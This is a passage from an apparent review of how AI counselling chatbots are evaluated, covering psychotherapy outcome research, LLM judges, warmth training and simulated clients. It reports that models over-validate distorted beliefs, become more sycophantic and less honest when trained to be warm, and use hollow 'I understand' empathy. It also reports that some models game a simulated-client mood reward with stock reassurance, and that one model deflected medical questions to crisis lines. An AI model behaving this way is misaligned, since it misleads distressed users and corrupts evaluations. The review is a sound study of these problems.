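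Competence scores may also be better at picking out extremes than at ranking those in between. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes* describes a study of CBT in which clients' outcomes did not rise steadily with their therapists' competence, but the most competent tenth of therapists had the best outcomes and the least competent tenth had the worst. If AI counsellors are similar, a rubric could help a developer reject a very bad model, but a lead of two or three marks would be little help in choosing between two decent ones.

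### Using a technique and using it well

The evidence is stronger against rubrics that count how often a counsellor uses a technique. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) pooled research on reflections from 43 groups with 2,710 clients. The studies recorded whether or how often therapists offered reflections, but not how good the reflections were. How often therapists reflected had almost no relation to outcome after therapy (0.03). It also didn't predict how clients would respond next or how a session would go overall. Complex reflections did no better than simple ones. Summaries and reflections of change talk did slightly better, at 0.15 and 0.12, but both results could be due to chance.

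The paper illustrates the problem with two moments from the therapy of a client it calls Paula. Someone counting reflections would give the therapist the same credit for both. In one, Paula says that she has started to stand up for herself but worries about going too far. The therapist describes this as a healthy balance between taking control and being too aggressive, and Paula readily agrees. In the other, from an earlier session, the therapist makes an ambitious guess about the self-criticism behind Paula's feelings of failure. Paula is silent, sighs deeply, waits almost nine seconds and says no.

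An average of zero could therefore mean that good reflections help and bad ones do harm. The average could also be zero despite a real benefit if therapists reflect more with clients who are struggling. Elliott and colleagues also entered a zero when a study reported only that a result was not significant, which may have lowered the average. These explanations don't make the number of reflections a good measure of a counsellor. The figure for empathy is much higher, at 0.28, and comes from people judging how well the therapist understood. An LLM judge that gives marks for paraphrasing may be counting reflections rather than measuring understanding.

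### Pressing on with the method

Technique may even do harm when a therapist relies on it to get past trouble in the relationship. *Predicting the Effect of Cognitive Therapy for Depression* (Castonguay, Goldfried and colleagues, 1996) studied 30 depressed clients who had cognitive therapy, some with medication as well. Clients improved more when the alliance was good and when they were emotionally involved in the sessions. They improved less when the therapist focused on distorted thoughts as the cause of their symptoms, a central idea of cognitive therapy.

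To find out why, the researchers looked more closely at the sessions. When the alliance was strained, some therapists pressed the cognitive explanation harder, which seemed to make the strain worse. These therapists are much like the mechanical counsellor in the objection. With only 30 clients, though, the study can't rule out that therapists pressed hardest with people who were already doing badly.

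*Effects of Training in Time-Limited Dynamic Psychotherapy* (Henry, Strupp and colleagues, 1993) describes a Vanderbilt University project that taught 16 experienced therapists to follow a manual for a short therapy focused on patterns in a client's relationships. After training, the therapists used the prescribed techniques more, but they also became less supportive of clients and more defensive. The researchers compared the therapists with themselves before training, so other changes over the same period could have contributed to these results.

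Training on a rubric did not have this effect on the main model in *TherapyGym*, which improved in understanding and interpersonal effectiveness as well as technique. This may be because the model's reward included the first two, whereas therapists can learn techniques from a manual without anyone checking how their manner changes. If so, that is a reason to keep relational items in a rubric even if they rarely determine which model ranks first.

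A therapist can also follow a method without pressing it on the client. Flückiger and colleagues reproduce part of a CBT session in which an anxious client calls the thought diary "damned silly stuff". The therapist asks whether he means the diary itself or the thoughts in it, without insisting on the diary or dropping it. The client soon admits that he is afraid of where an honest look at his wilder side might lead, and unsure whether to discuss the diary with his wife. The therapist has kept to the plan and strengthened the alliance in the same few minutes, so it would be hard to say whether the method or the alliance helped.

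If too little adherence and too much are both bad for clients, the usual correlation between adherence and outcomes could be close to zero even though adherence matters a lot. Some research has found that clients do best with moderate adherence. *Treatment adherence* looks at flexibility instead, and proposes that outcomes may depend on how much a therapist's adherence varies during one client's treatment. A rubric that adds up marks for technique can't reward moderation, because performing another technique correctly never lowers the total.

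### What else could explain the correlations

A good relationship may predict recovery without causing it. A client whose mood lifts in the second week may start to think more highly of her therapist, so that early improvement produces the good alliance. People who are trusting and not very ill may also find it easier to get on with a therapist and to recover. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes*, describe a continuing debate about whether the alliance is only a by-product of early improvement or clients' characteristics.

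An alliance measured early in treatment is less likely to be a result of improvement, because clients have had less time to improve. According to *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022), the early alliance predicts about 5 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 8 per cent for the alliance in general. As the title suggests, a better alliance may reduce symptoms, and fewer symptoms may also improve the alliance.

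Ratings of competence have the same problem, because a client who is getting better is easier to work with and can make a therapist look more skilful. When a study included several competence ratings, Power and colleagues used the one closest to the end of therapy, by which time many clients would have improved.

Strunk and colleagues (2010) used the CTRS to rate therapists' competence in sessions with 60 people in cognitive therapy for depression. Early in treatment, higher scores for a session predicted a larger drop in symptoms by the next one. Muse (2013) lists this among the evidence that competence may affect outcomes, at least in depression, and says unreliable ratings may explain why other studies disagree. The result is some of the best support for using the CTRS, although it doesn't show which of the eleven items predicted the improvement.

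There is also a statistical reason why technique may look less important than it is. Researchers who run trials select, train and supervise therapists so that they all deliver the treatment properly. If the therapists hardly differ in adherence, adherence can't explain much of the difference between their clients. When the spread of adherence in a trial is a fraction u of its spread in ordinary clinics, a correlation of r in those clinics shrinks to:

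r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With half the usual spread, a correlation of 0.20 would fall to about 0.10. Power and colleagues accept that technique may matter more in routine care than their averages suggest.

Chatbots differ from one another far more than trained therapists do, which limits what we can infer about them from studies of human therapists. Some, like the untrained model in *TherapyGym*, hardly attempt CBT at all. Studies of therapists who all deliver a recognisable form of CBT can show that a little more adherence makes little difference, but not that a counsellor could leave out CBT altogether and do just as well.

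### Evidence from AI

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Therabot's developers had trained a language model on expert-written conversations that drew largely on CBT. The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to use Therabot for four weeks and the rest to a waiting list. Symptoms of all three problems fell more in the Therabot group, whose depressive symptoms fell by about half on average. Users also rated their working alliance with Therabot about as highly as clients in other research had rated theirs with human therapists.

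The Therabot trial shows that people can feel they have a good working relationship with a machine, and can improve while using it, but it doesn't show that the relationship caused the improvement. The people on the waiting list had no chatbot, so Therabot's CBT techniques, its warmth, the attention and the users' expectations could each have contributed. To test the fourth premise, researchers would need to know whether the users who felt best understood also improved most.

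Language models can also help researchers study human therapy. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 119,233 client utterances from 1,573 sessions. A language model scored the therapist's empathy and exploration (encouraging the client to say more) in each turn, then scored how much the client disclosed in reply. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of trained students. Clients disclosed slightly more after empathic replies and after exploratory ones, with a coefficient of 0.086 for each.

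Clients also expressed more sadness, anxiety and fear after such replies, and slightly less enjoyment. That may well be a good sign, since people often need to talk about what hurts. Automatic tests that reward a counsellor when the client sounds happier may therefore penalise a reply that helped someone say something difficult.

Rapport in the previous session did not predict disclosure, but this seems to be weak evidence against the importance of the relationship, because rapport may have varied too little to predict anything. The sessions came from only 37 clients, who averaged more than forty each, and people who stay in therapy that long presumably get on with their therapists. Chen and colleagues also measured what clients said during sessions rather than whether they recovered, and a client can disclose a lot without getting better.

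Neither the Therabot trial nor this analysis links an AI counsellor's rubric score to its clients' improvement. *TherapyGym*, CounselingEval, CARE-Bench and PsychEval can't either, because their clients are simulated. The assumption that a higher score on these tests means a better chance of recovery comes from research on human therapists.

A trial like Therabot's could test the assumption if judges also scored the transcripts. It would need about 270 users to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.17. Developers could also build two versions of the same chatbot, one stronger on technique and the other on understanding, and assign clients to them at random, which is very hard to do with human therapists. Any reliable difference in recovery would then come from the chatbots, not from which clients happened to find their counsellor easy to talk to.

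## What goes wrong when warmth itself is rewarded

Clients who feel understood tend to improve more, yet most rubrics give few marks for understanding and warmth. If a rubric adds marks for warmth, a judge can only reward warmth that shows in the text, and the easiest kinds to spot are comfort, praise and agreement. LLM judges already mark these generously, so a model trained on their marks will tend to comfort, praise and agree. This is a problem because many people who seek counselling hold bleak beliefs that a counsellor shouldn't agree with. Asking clients to do the scoring might not expose the problem, because most people like being agreed with.

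### Confirming what the client fears

Over-validation means agreeing with a client's distorted or dangerous belief in order to be supportive. In an invented case, a man who has been off work with depression for three weeks tells a chatbot, "Nobody from the office has messaged me. They're all glad I'm gone."

A warm chatbot might answer, "I'm so sorry. It must hurt terribly to find out that people you've worked with for years don't care about you. You deserve so much better." He was guessing what his colleagues think, but the chatbot treats his guess as fact. If he believes the reply, he may not pick up when a colleague rings. A plainer reply would be, "Three weeks is a long time to hear nothing. Do you know what your manager told them?" This acknowledges that the silence is hard but leaves open the reason for it, which may be that the manager asked everyone to let him rest.

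A judge looking for signs of warmth would prefer the first reply, which contains an apology, a named feeling and a compliment. That preference would be a mistake even if his colleagues turned out to be glad, because the chatbot had no way of knowing they would be.

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that real models over-validate. The study comes from the same project as *Therapy as an NLP Task* and adds other companies' models, all released by 2024. The researchers identified 15 ethical violations from the volunteer counsellors' discussions of 110 practice sessions and three psychologists' comments on the 27 recreated ones.

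In one recreated session, a client believed that her father wished she had never been born. The chatbot called this "a very significant pain" and a heavy burden. All three psychologists thought this reply made things worse by reinforcing her belief instead of challenging it. Yet the chatbot had described the belief as her feeling, and a person-centred counsellor might have said much the same. The psychologists' concern came from the rest of the session, in which the client seemed out of touch with reality and was imagining whole conversations. A judge who scored only that reply could reasonably have given it a high mark.

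The practitioners also found the models rigid. One chatbot kept classifying quite different thoughts as black-and-white thinking. The same model can evidently apply theory mechanically and agree too readily. Extra marks for warmth would not fix the first fault and might make the second worse. The study shows that over-validation happens, but Iftikhar and colleagues don't report how often each violation occurred or whether human counsellors commit them too.

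### Training models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested the effects of training language models to be warm. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of the chatbot's replies in a warmer style. They instructed GPT-4o to keep every fact unchanged while expressing empathy, offering reassurance and validating the user's feelings (the instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 2025). They then trained five models from 2024 to imitate the new replies.

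They gave the original and warm versions of each model questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong, depending on the subject. The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. (The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which can't be the average for plain questions.)

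The gap was wider in the situations counsellors meet most often, growing to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief. Researchers call agreeing with a user's wrong belief sycophancy, and in counselling it takes the form of over-validation. The original models did it too, but the warm ones were about 40 per cent more likely to. The Oxford Internet Institute's web page about the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives an example. Most models will tell a user that coughing doesn't prevent a heart attack, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

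The researchers also checked whether any retraining would have done the same damage. They rewrote the replies in a cold style, concise and free of emotion, and trained three of the models on those. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, except for the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. So most of the warm versions hadn't become less capable, but they seem to have become less accurate when questions came up in conversation.

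These were factual questions, whereas a question like what a man's colleagues think of him has no answer key. However, Ibrahim and colleagues also report early evidence that the warm models affirmed users too readily when giving personal advice. But the models were trained on conversations about many topics, and a model might learn a better kind of warmth from counsellors who disagree with clients kindly. For this reason, the researchers suggest training on replies from skilled therapists.

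### What a neutral comparison changes

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argued in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the earlier team had blamed warmth for harm that came from the training itself. Training a model on a new kind of text can make it worse at things it used to do well. They therefore rebuilt the experiment using three models with about 8 billion parameters each and 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as the earlier team used. They also added a version trained on ChatGPT's original replies with no change of tone.

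The neutral training did at least as much damage as the warm training, so warmth can't have caused the losses that occurred without it. One test measures honesty by whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, for example when a user demands an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. Llama 3.1 8B's honesty score fell from 0.50 to 0.34 after neutral training and to 0.42 after warm training. A DeepSeek model's score fell from 0.68 to 0.42 after neutral training and to 0.57 after warm training.

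This doesn't explain why the cold versions in the first study lost so little, and Shi and colleagues don't discuss those versions in their main argument. Model size may explain the difference. The cold versions were all of larger models, and the first study's only 8-billion-parameter model was the one that lost general knowledge. Perhaps small models lose a lot of knowledge whatever the tone of the training data, especially with ten times as much of it, while larger models keep their knowledge, so tone makes the difference. Neither team trained a neutral version of a larger model, which would settle the question.

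Shi and colleagues' second experiment implicates warmth more than their title suggests. They collected 4,803 prompts resembling the tests and had GPT-4o answer each twice, once warmly and once in a tone suited to the subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support, and firm when the user was wrong. Most of the earlier damage disappeared, but honesty still fell in all three models that learned to be warm about everything.

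| Model | Honesty before training | Always warm | Tone suited to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The honesty test has only 125 questions, so Qwen's drop could be due to chance. The models with varied tones may have done better because their training included disagreement, not because they were less warm. That would be good news for counselling, since counsellors can disagree without being cold.

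Adding an expression of sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to a question raised honesty in all six versions tested but lowered medical reasoning scores in five. The original Llama model sometimes referred upset users to crisis services instead of answering their medical questions.

Shi and colleagues also criticise the first study's automatic measure of warmth, which compares how likely a text would be after words such as "My friend said" with how likely it would be after "The stranger said". When people had judged one of two replies more empathic, the measure scored that reply higher only 31 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because human raters had also found the retrained models warmer. But a developer who used the measure as a reward for empathy would be training the model for something other than empathy.

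### Users who missed a model's empathy

In early 2026, OpenAI announced it was retiring GPT-4o, and thousands of users protested that the newer models were cold. Keeman and Keeman tested this complaint in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) by running three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations, five times each. An automated tool made by their own company scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

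| Quality | GPT-4o (2024) | o4-mini (2025) | GPT-5-mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy between the models were not statistically significant, but GPT-5-mini was significantly better than GPT-4o at detecting crises and significantly worse at avoiding unsafe advice. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis detection score fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. With a user who had panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-4o scored 9.68. Giving extra marks for empathy would not have helped a developer notice either change.

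Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handled risk for a loss of empathy, but their evidence doesn't establish this. No human checked the scores, and all three models scored so close to the top of the scale that a real difference would have been hard to detect. The tool scored expressed empathy, whereas the protesters were describing felt empathy, and the two often differ. Many protesters had also probably compared GPT-4o with a successor larger than GPT-5-mini.

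### Marks for attunement instead of warmth

The same researchers have since built aipsy-bench, a test that tries to exclude empty warmth through its definition of empathy. *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), a study of how well language models can do the scoring, describes the test. It has 20 scripted conversations and six qualities scored from 0 to 5. It defines empathy as attunement, or how well a reply responds to the person's actual state, and a reply that only validates can get at most 3. "You deserve so much better" would probably hit that limit. Empathy makes up a fifth of the total, so the cap can lower an overall score by at most 0.4 out of 5.

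The cap also depends on a judge that can recognise performative validation. Keeman and Keeman had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score 3,000 replies, and the three agreed less on empathy (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24) than on any other quality. A psychologist also scored 173 of the replies. His agreement with the judges' average, measured by an intraclass correlation, was 0.69 on keeping appropriate boundaries but only 0.18 on empathy. Claude came closest to him on empathy, at 0.35, and the other two hardly agreed with him. The judges' average mark was only 0.21 points above his. Where they differed most from him, though, the judges gave 4 or 5 to warm but hollow replies that he had given 1 or 2.

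In the worst case, the user was holding blades. The assistant replied warmly and tried to calm the user, but it offered no crisis resources and didn't involve the parent who was there. Gemini gave the reply full marks for empathy, and the psychologist gave it 0. His mark is debatable, because a reply can respond well to someone's fear and still fail to protect them. If a safety failure removes all the marks for empathy, the empathy and safety items partly measure the same thing. The psychologist was also the only human rater and had helped design the test, so some of the disagreement may reflect his own standards.

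Keeman and Keeman then trained a smaller model, aipsy-judge-1.0, to reproduce a weighted blend of the three judges' marks, in which Claude's marks counted for 60 per cent on empathy. Training raised the new judge's agreement with this blend on empathy from 0.50 to 0.71, but this doesn't measure agreement with a psychologist. As the researchers point out, even the best of the three judges gave the reply to the user with the blades a 4 for empathy, so a model trained on their marks can't learn to give it a 0. Detecting a crisis was much easier. The three judges mostly agreed on whether one was present, and the trained judge caught 92 per cent of the crises identified by the blend.

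*K-Bench* (2026) tries to assess support and safety together. Ten people, including clinicians and patients, were consulted for the benchmark. They wanted to know whether a model could keep up a competent therapeutic conversation while it explored the risk, not just whether it noticed a crisis.

### Whether "I understand" deceives the user

Iftikhar and colleagues use the term "deceptive empathy" for phrases such as "I hear you" and "I understand" that give users a false sense of connection. In one session, a client whose mother had died said she kept busy at work to avoid her feelings. The chatbot answered, "Oh, dear friend. I see you." All the practitioners considered such features unethical.

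The best argument for their view is that these words can mislead people. When a human counsellor says "I understand", the client takes it that somebody has listened and cares what happens to her, and this may affect how much she confides. When a chatbot says it, there may be nobody who listened or cares. Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as how far its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. If a model has no intentions, a developer who trains it to be warm in this sense is training it to create a false belief. The developer is responsible for this whether or not a machine can lie. Lonely and distressed users are probably the most likely to be misled, and the practitioners feared that they would become dependent on the chatbot.

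But "I understand" often means only that the speaker has followed what was said. A chatbot that goes on to ask the right question has followed in the way that matters for the conversation, and a user who knows it is software needn't assume more. Iftikhar and colleagues also argue that a model that refers to itself is necessarily deceptive, because it has no self to refer to. By that reasoning, "I can't open that file" would also be deceptive. Even the practitioners wanted some warmth. One psychologist criticised a chatbot for turning away a client in distress, and thought it should have referred her to a crisis line "with empathy and compassion", which would be hard to do without expressing concern.

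Which side is right depends largely on what users infer from these phrases, and the study didn't survey them. Some phrases are deceptive on either view, such as a chatbot's claim that it has had sleepless nights too. A rubric could avoid most of the dispute by giving full credit for showing understanding and none for claiming it. For example, the question about what the manager had told everyone would earn credit because it shows understanding.

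### Whether warmth and accuracy conflict

If a model could become warmer only by becoming less accurate, no instruction would improve both warmth and accuracy. Shi and colleagues tested eight instructions, four of which are shown here, on two models from 2024 without retraining them. GPT-4o scored the models' answers to counselling questions for empathy, out of 5. The honesty scores come from the same 125-question test as before.

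| Instruction | GPT-4o-mini: empathy | GPT-4o-mini: honesty | Llama 3.1 8B: empathy | Llama 3.1 8B: honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, no emotional language | 3.67 | 0.12 | 3.47 | 0.50 |
| Warm about everything, as in the first study | 4.34 | 0.44 | 4.67 | 0.38 |
| Warmth above all else | 4.73 | 0.51 | 4.69 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy first, warmth where appropriate | 3.79 | 0.66 | 3.78 | 0.85 |

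Telling both models to put accuracy first made them more honest and slightly more empathic than the concise instruction did. Honesty and empathy therefore don't necessarily conflict. But the instructions that scored highest for empathy produced less honesty than putting accuracy first, so there seems to be a trade-off near the top of the empathy scale.

The scale may cause part of the problem. This judge gives a 4 or 5 only to replies that are "validating", and its instructions say not to confuse empathy with correctness. The reply telling the man that his colleagues don't care about him could score a 5, while the question about his manager might get a 3. A model could score higher on this scale without being any better at understanding people.

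A more careful definition of empathy may not be enough, however. Shi and colleagues also trained a small model with a reward based on Barrett-Lennard's three phases of empathy. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, but honesty fell from 0.26 to 0.20 and factual recall from 0.35 to 0.29. This was a single training run, and the drop in honesty amounts to about eight questions, so it could be chance. Still, the reward did not check the model's replies against known facts, so it did little to encourage accuracy.

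Most of the conflict therefore seems to come from rewarding warmth without regard to what the reply affirms. But some of it is real, because a client may badly want to hear that he is right when he isn't, and an honest reply will then please him less at that moment, however kindly the counsellor puts it. CBT counsellors handle this with guided discovery, which leaves the client to test the belief for himself. Giving guided discovery more weight in the rubric would be a safer correction than adding marks for warmth, but it would require a judge that can score it, and Huang and colleagues' two clinicians agreed less on that item than on any other.

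## Letting simulated and real clients score the session

An observer can only guess whether a client felt understood, so it makes sense to ask the client. In research on human therapy, clients' ratings of empathy predicted improvement at least as well as observers' ratings did. When the client is simulated, there is no person to ask, but some developers have the simulation score the session anyway. Others involve people, either to help choose what the test measures or to play the client.

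### A mood that changes with every reply

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a system from the Chinese technology company Tencent. A language model plays someone who wants the kind of support friends and family give, not professional counselling. Before the conversation, the model receives a persona, the events leading up to it, what the person openly wants, and a hidden intention, such as just wanting to vent. It also receives rules for how this person would react to different kinds of reply.

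After each chatbot reply, the model answers a fixed series of questions about how the person would take it. It writes out the person's private thoughts and raises or lowers a mood score that runs from 0 to 100. It then answers more questions to work out what somebody in that mood would say next. The chatbot sees only what the person says, and the final mood score is its score for the conversation.

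Suppose the simulated person is a nurse who asks whether to complain about missing a promotion. Her hidden intention is to talk about how humiliated she feels that the job went to someone she had trained. Her mood score starts at 50. The chatbot explains how to file a grievance, she thinks, "I suppose that's useful, but it's more work for me," and the score falls to 44. Then the chatbot asks who got the job, and the score rises to 60. An observer who read only the transcript might have preferred the advice, since she asked for it.

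SAGE's main attraction is that its score can depend on something the client hasn't said. Many of Carebot's users found its replies too practical, although outside reviewers had liked them. A simulated carer who wanted to be listened to but didn't say so might have revealed the problem earlier.

Zhang and colleagues report that SAGE's mood scores correlated at 0.82 with ratings on Barrett-Lennard's inventory, but no person filled in the inventory. The language model DeepSeek-V3 played the client and wrote the client's thoughts to explain each change of mood. It then judged how well those thoughts matched twelve of the inventory's statements. The correlation mostly shows that the model's explanations fitted its own scores, so it isn't strong evidence that SAGE measures felt empathy.

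A more informative check gave four human annotators the same information as the model at 100 points in the conversations and asked them whether the person's mood should rise or fall. The model agreed with each annotator 85 per cent of the time on average, while the annotators agreed with one another 79 per cent of the time. So SAGE can predict the direction of a mood change about as well as an outsider can. But the annotators didn't estimate the size of the change, and none of them was the person asking for help.

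### Training a chatbot to raise the score

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) divided SAGE's score, the client's final mood, by 100 and used it as a reward for reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was trained on 500 scenarios in conversations of up to ten turns. Its average score on SAGE's test rose from 13.3 to 79.2. The top model in SAGE's ranking, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, had scored 79.9.

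Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because anyone can read the reasoning behind each change in the simulated client's mood. Researchers often use the term in mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with the correct one, but there is no correct answer for how a simulated client felt. DeepSeek-V3 also played the clients in both training and testing by default, so the trained model had already learned which replies that client scored highly. In a separate test of everyday chat, the trained model scored 62.1 and GPT-4o scored 80.9.

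The researchers trained some versions of the model to plan each reply before writing it and others to reply directly. The versions that replied directly tended to settle on generic phrases such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone", yet they scored 61.7 and 68.3, depending on the training method, about as high as OpenAI's o3 (2025), at 62.7. The simulated clients preferred the versions that planned, which scored 72.0 and 79.2, but they still rated stock reassurance too highly to be much protection against mechanical counselling.

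A client's mood also doesn't always show whether she feels understood. The nurse might cry when the chatbot asks who got the job, because somebody has finally asked the right question. A reward based on mood could teach a chatbot to avoid asking such questions. Wang and colleagues told the model that it was talking to a friend and should improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer, but over-validation can achieve both.

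### One model in three roles

*Ψ-Arena* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to play 100 clients, whose profiles are based on conversations with people who had sought help online. Each client talks to the chatbot for 25 rounds. GPT-4o then scores the session as the client, as a supervisor and as the counsellor. The client's scale covers qualities such as trust and empathy, the supervisor's covers professional skill and ethics, and the counsellor's is a self-assessment.

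The researchers tested eight models twice, once with the plain instruction to be a helpful assistant and once with instructions to act as a psychological counsellor. The table shows the client's and the supervisor's average marks per item, out of 4.

| Model | Client, plain | Client, counsellor | Supervisor, plain | Supervisor, counsellor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.68 | 2.61 | 2.60 | 2.66 |
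| GLM-4-Plus | 2.58 | 2.53 | 2.41 | 2.64 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 2.61 | 2.64 | 2.71 | 2.77 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.47 | 2.63 | 2.53 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.73 | 2.69 | 2.69 | 2.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 2.62 | 2.71 | 2.68 | 2.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.58 | 2.64 | 2.60 | 2.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.66 | 2.75 | 2.65 | 2.87 |

The counsellor instructions raised the supervisor's mark for all eight models but lowered the client's for three. On average, the supervisor's mark rose by 0.13 and the client's by 0.03. These changes are small, but critics could take them as a sign that professional behaviour pleases professionals more than clients. With the counsellor instructions, the client and supervisor ranked the models similarly (rank correlation 0.79) and put the same models first and last.

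Zhu and colleagues describe the supervisor as stricter than the client because between 14 and 47 per cent of sessions passed on the supervisor's scale and between 43 and 72 per cent on the client's. This difference comes from the pass marks, which are an average above 3 per item for the supervisor and a little over 2.6 for the client. When the models had the counsellor instructions, the supervisor gave all eight a higher average mark than the client did. The overall pass rates are also hard to interpret. A session is supposed to pass overall only if it passes on all three scales, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an overall rate of 84 per cent and a supervisor rate of 47 per cent.

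Two psychology graduate students ranked 30 of the conversations on the same scales. They agreed well with GPT-4o, with an average kappa of 0.73 for the client's scale. But the students were guessing at the client's experience too, and three judgments from the same model aren't independent. PsychEval's client-side instruments have the same weakness, since a language model also fills those in.

### Real people's criteria, a machine's verdict

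*PsychePass* used feedback from real people to help choose what to measure. About 200 participants had counselling sessions with several language models over a month and gave feedback on the replies as they went. The researchers identified recurring standards in this feedback, and experts screened and merged them into twelve qualities, including empathy, skill, crisis handling and memory for what the client has said.

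No real client scored the models in the test itself. A language model plays 100 clients who follow a script of probes. One client says he wishes he could talk to his dead father face to face, which gives the counsellor an opening to suggest the "empty chair" exercise, in which people address an absent person as if he were in the room. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then reads two counsellors' sessions with the same client and picks a winner for each quality. Over four rounds, the tournament pairs counsellors with similar records and turns their results into ratings, using this formula for the chance that A beats B:

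P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) ÷ 400))

Two counsellors with equal ratings each have an even chance of winning a contest, and a counsellor rated 100 points above its opponent has a 64 per cent chance. The published ratings seem too close together, because GPT-5.2 led the weakest model by only 99 points yet won 82 per cent of its contests, mostly against opponents much better than that model.

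GPT-5.2 (2025) came first overall but only fifth for empathy. PsyLLM, a model built for counselling, beat it on empathy but finished seventh overall. The overall ranking therefore put a less empathic counsellor ahead of a more empathic one, as critics fear. But GPT-5.2 also came first for crisis handling and ethics, so it didn't win on therapy technique alone.

Two experienced counsellors checked some of the judge's verdicts. They almost always agreed with the judge when it compared a strong model with a weak one. When it compared two strong models, their kappa with the judge was about 0.57, while their kappa with each other was 0.85. The judge is therefore least reliable when comparing two decent models, which is the choice developers face most often.

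The researchers also used the verdicts to train a small model. It improved on nine qualities, including empathy, but got worse at suggestions, crisis handling and ethics. They explain that general-purpose models tend to give direct advice and that the training may have reduced this habit. That could explain why its suggestions got worse, but the decline in crisis handling is still worrying.

### Clients who don't play along

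A simulated client's score can be useful even though the client feels nothing, because the score is a prediction of how a person with that history would feel, and such predictions can be accurate. But in *Multi-Session Client-Centered Treatment Outcome Evaluation in Psychotherapy*, Na, Shen and colleagues (2024) object to ClientCAST, an earlier system in which simulated clients fill in questionnaires about their therapy. They consider these answers fabricated and propose estimating a client's symptoms only from what the client has said.

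Their method scores each kind of symptom the client shows, then compares the average score before and after therapy. This keeps the evidence traceable, but the average can mislead. A client who scores 4 for depression and 1 for anxiety averages 2.5. If therapy cures only the anxiety, depression is the only symptom left to score, so the average rises to 4 and the client seems to have got worse.

A prediction also depends on a believable client, and language models tend to be too agreeable. *Beyond Compliance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several client simulators in conversations with the same counsellor model. In Patient-Ψ, the source of *TherapyGym*'s clients, 88 per cent of the client's replies were cooperative. A client this cooperative may accept homework from a counsellor who hasn't listened.

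Liu and colleagues built a more difficult simulated client, ResistClient. They started with 1,849 real counselling conversations in Chinese and looked for remarks likely to touch on a sensitive subject. A language model then rewrote the client's next few replies to make the client, for example, evasive, defensive, emotional or controlling. They needed these rewrites because public collections contain little resistance, partly for ethical reasons and partly to protect clients' privacy. They then trained ResistClient on the rewritten conversations to consider the client's history and current state before reacting.

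Only 61 per cent of ResistClient's replies were cooperative. Experts rated its behaviour 2.39 out of 3 for realism, against 1.87 for Patient-Ψ. This makes it a better test, but it doesn't show that 61 per cent is a realistic rate, because ResistClient learned from mostly synthetic examples of resistance. The eight counsellor models tested against it met resistance in 38 to 52 per cent of exchanges, and most had trouble getting the session back on course afterwards.

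*Stress-testing with Reddit users*

In *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, Heo, Jin and Jo (2026) measured how much agreeable clients inflate a chatbot's score. They trained a simulator on 11,066 Reddit conversations, keeping the short, rude and reluctant messages that other researchers often filter out. Users of the simulator can set nine features of the client, including how much the client writes, discloses and resists advice. Seven chatbots then talked to these clients and to clients from earlier simulators.

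GPT-4o-mini scored the conversations. Two graduate students in clinical psychology also scored 60 of them, to check whether GPT-4o-mini was giving chatbots lower scores just because their clients were unpleasant. The table shows how much lower the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were with the more varied clients than with clients from a cooperative simulator.

| Quality | Fall in human marks | Fall in automatic marks |
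|---|---|---|
| Identifying the problem | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Comforting | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Suggestions | 1.58 | 1.07 |
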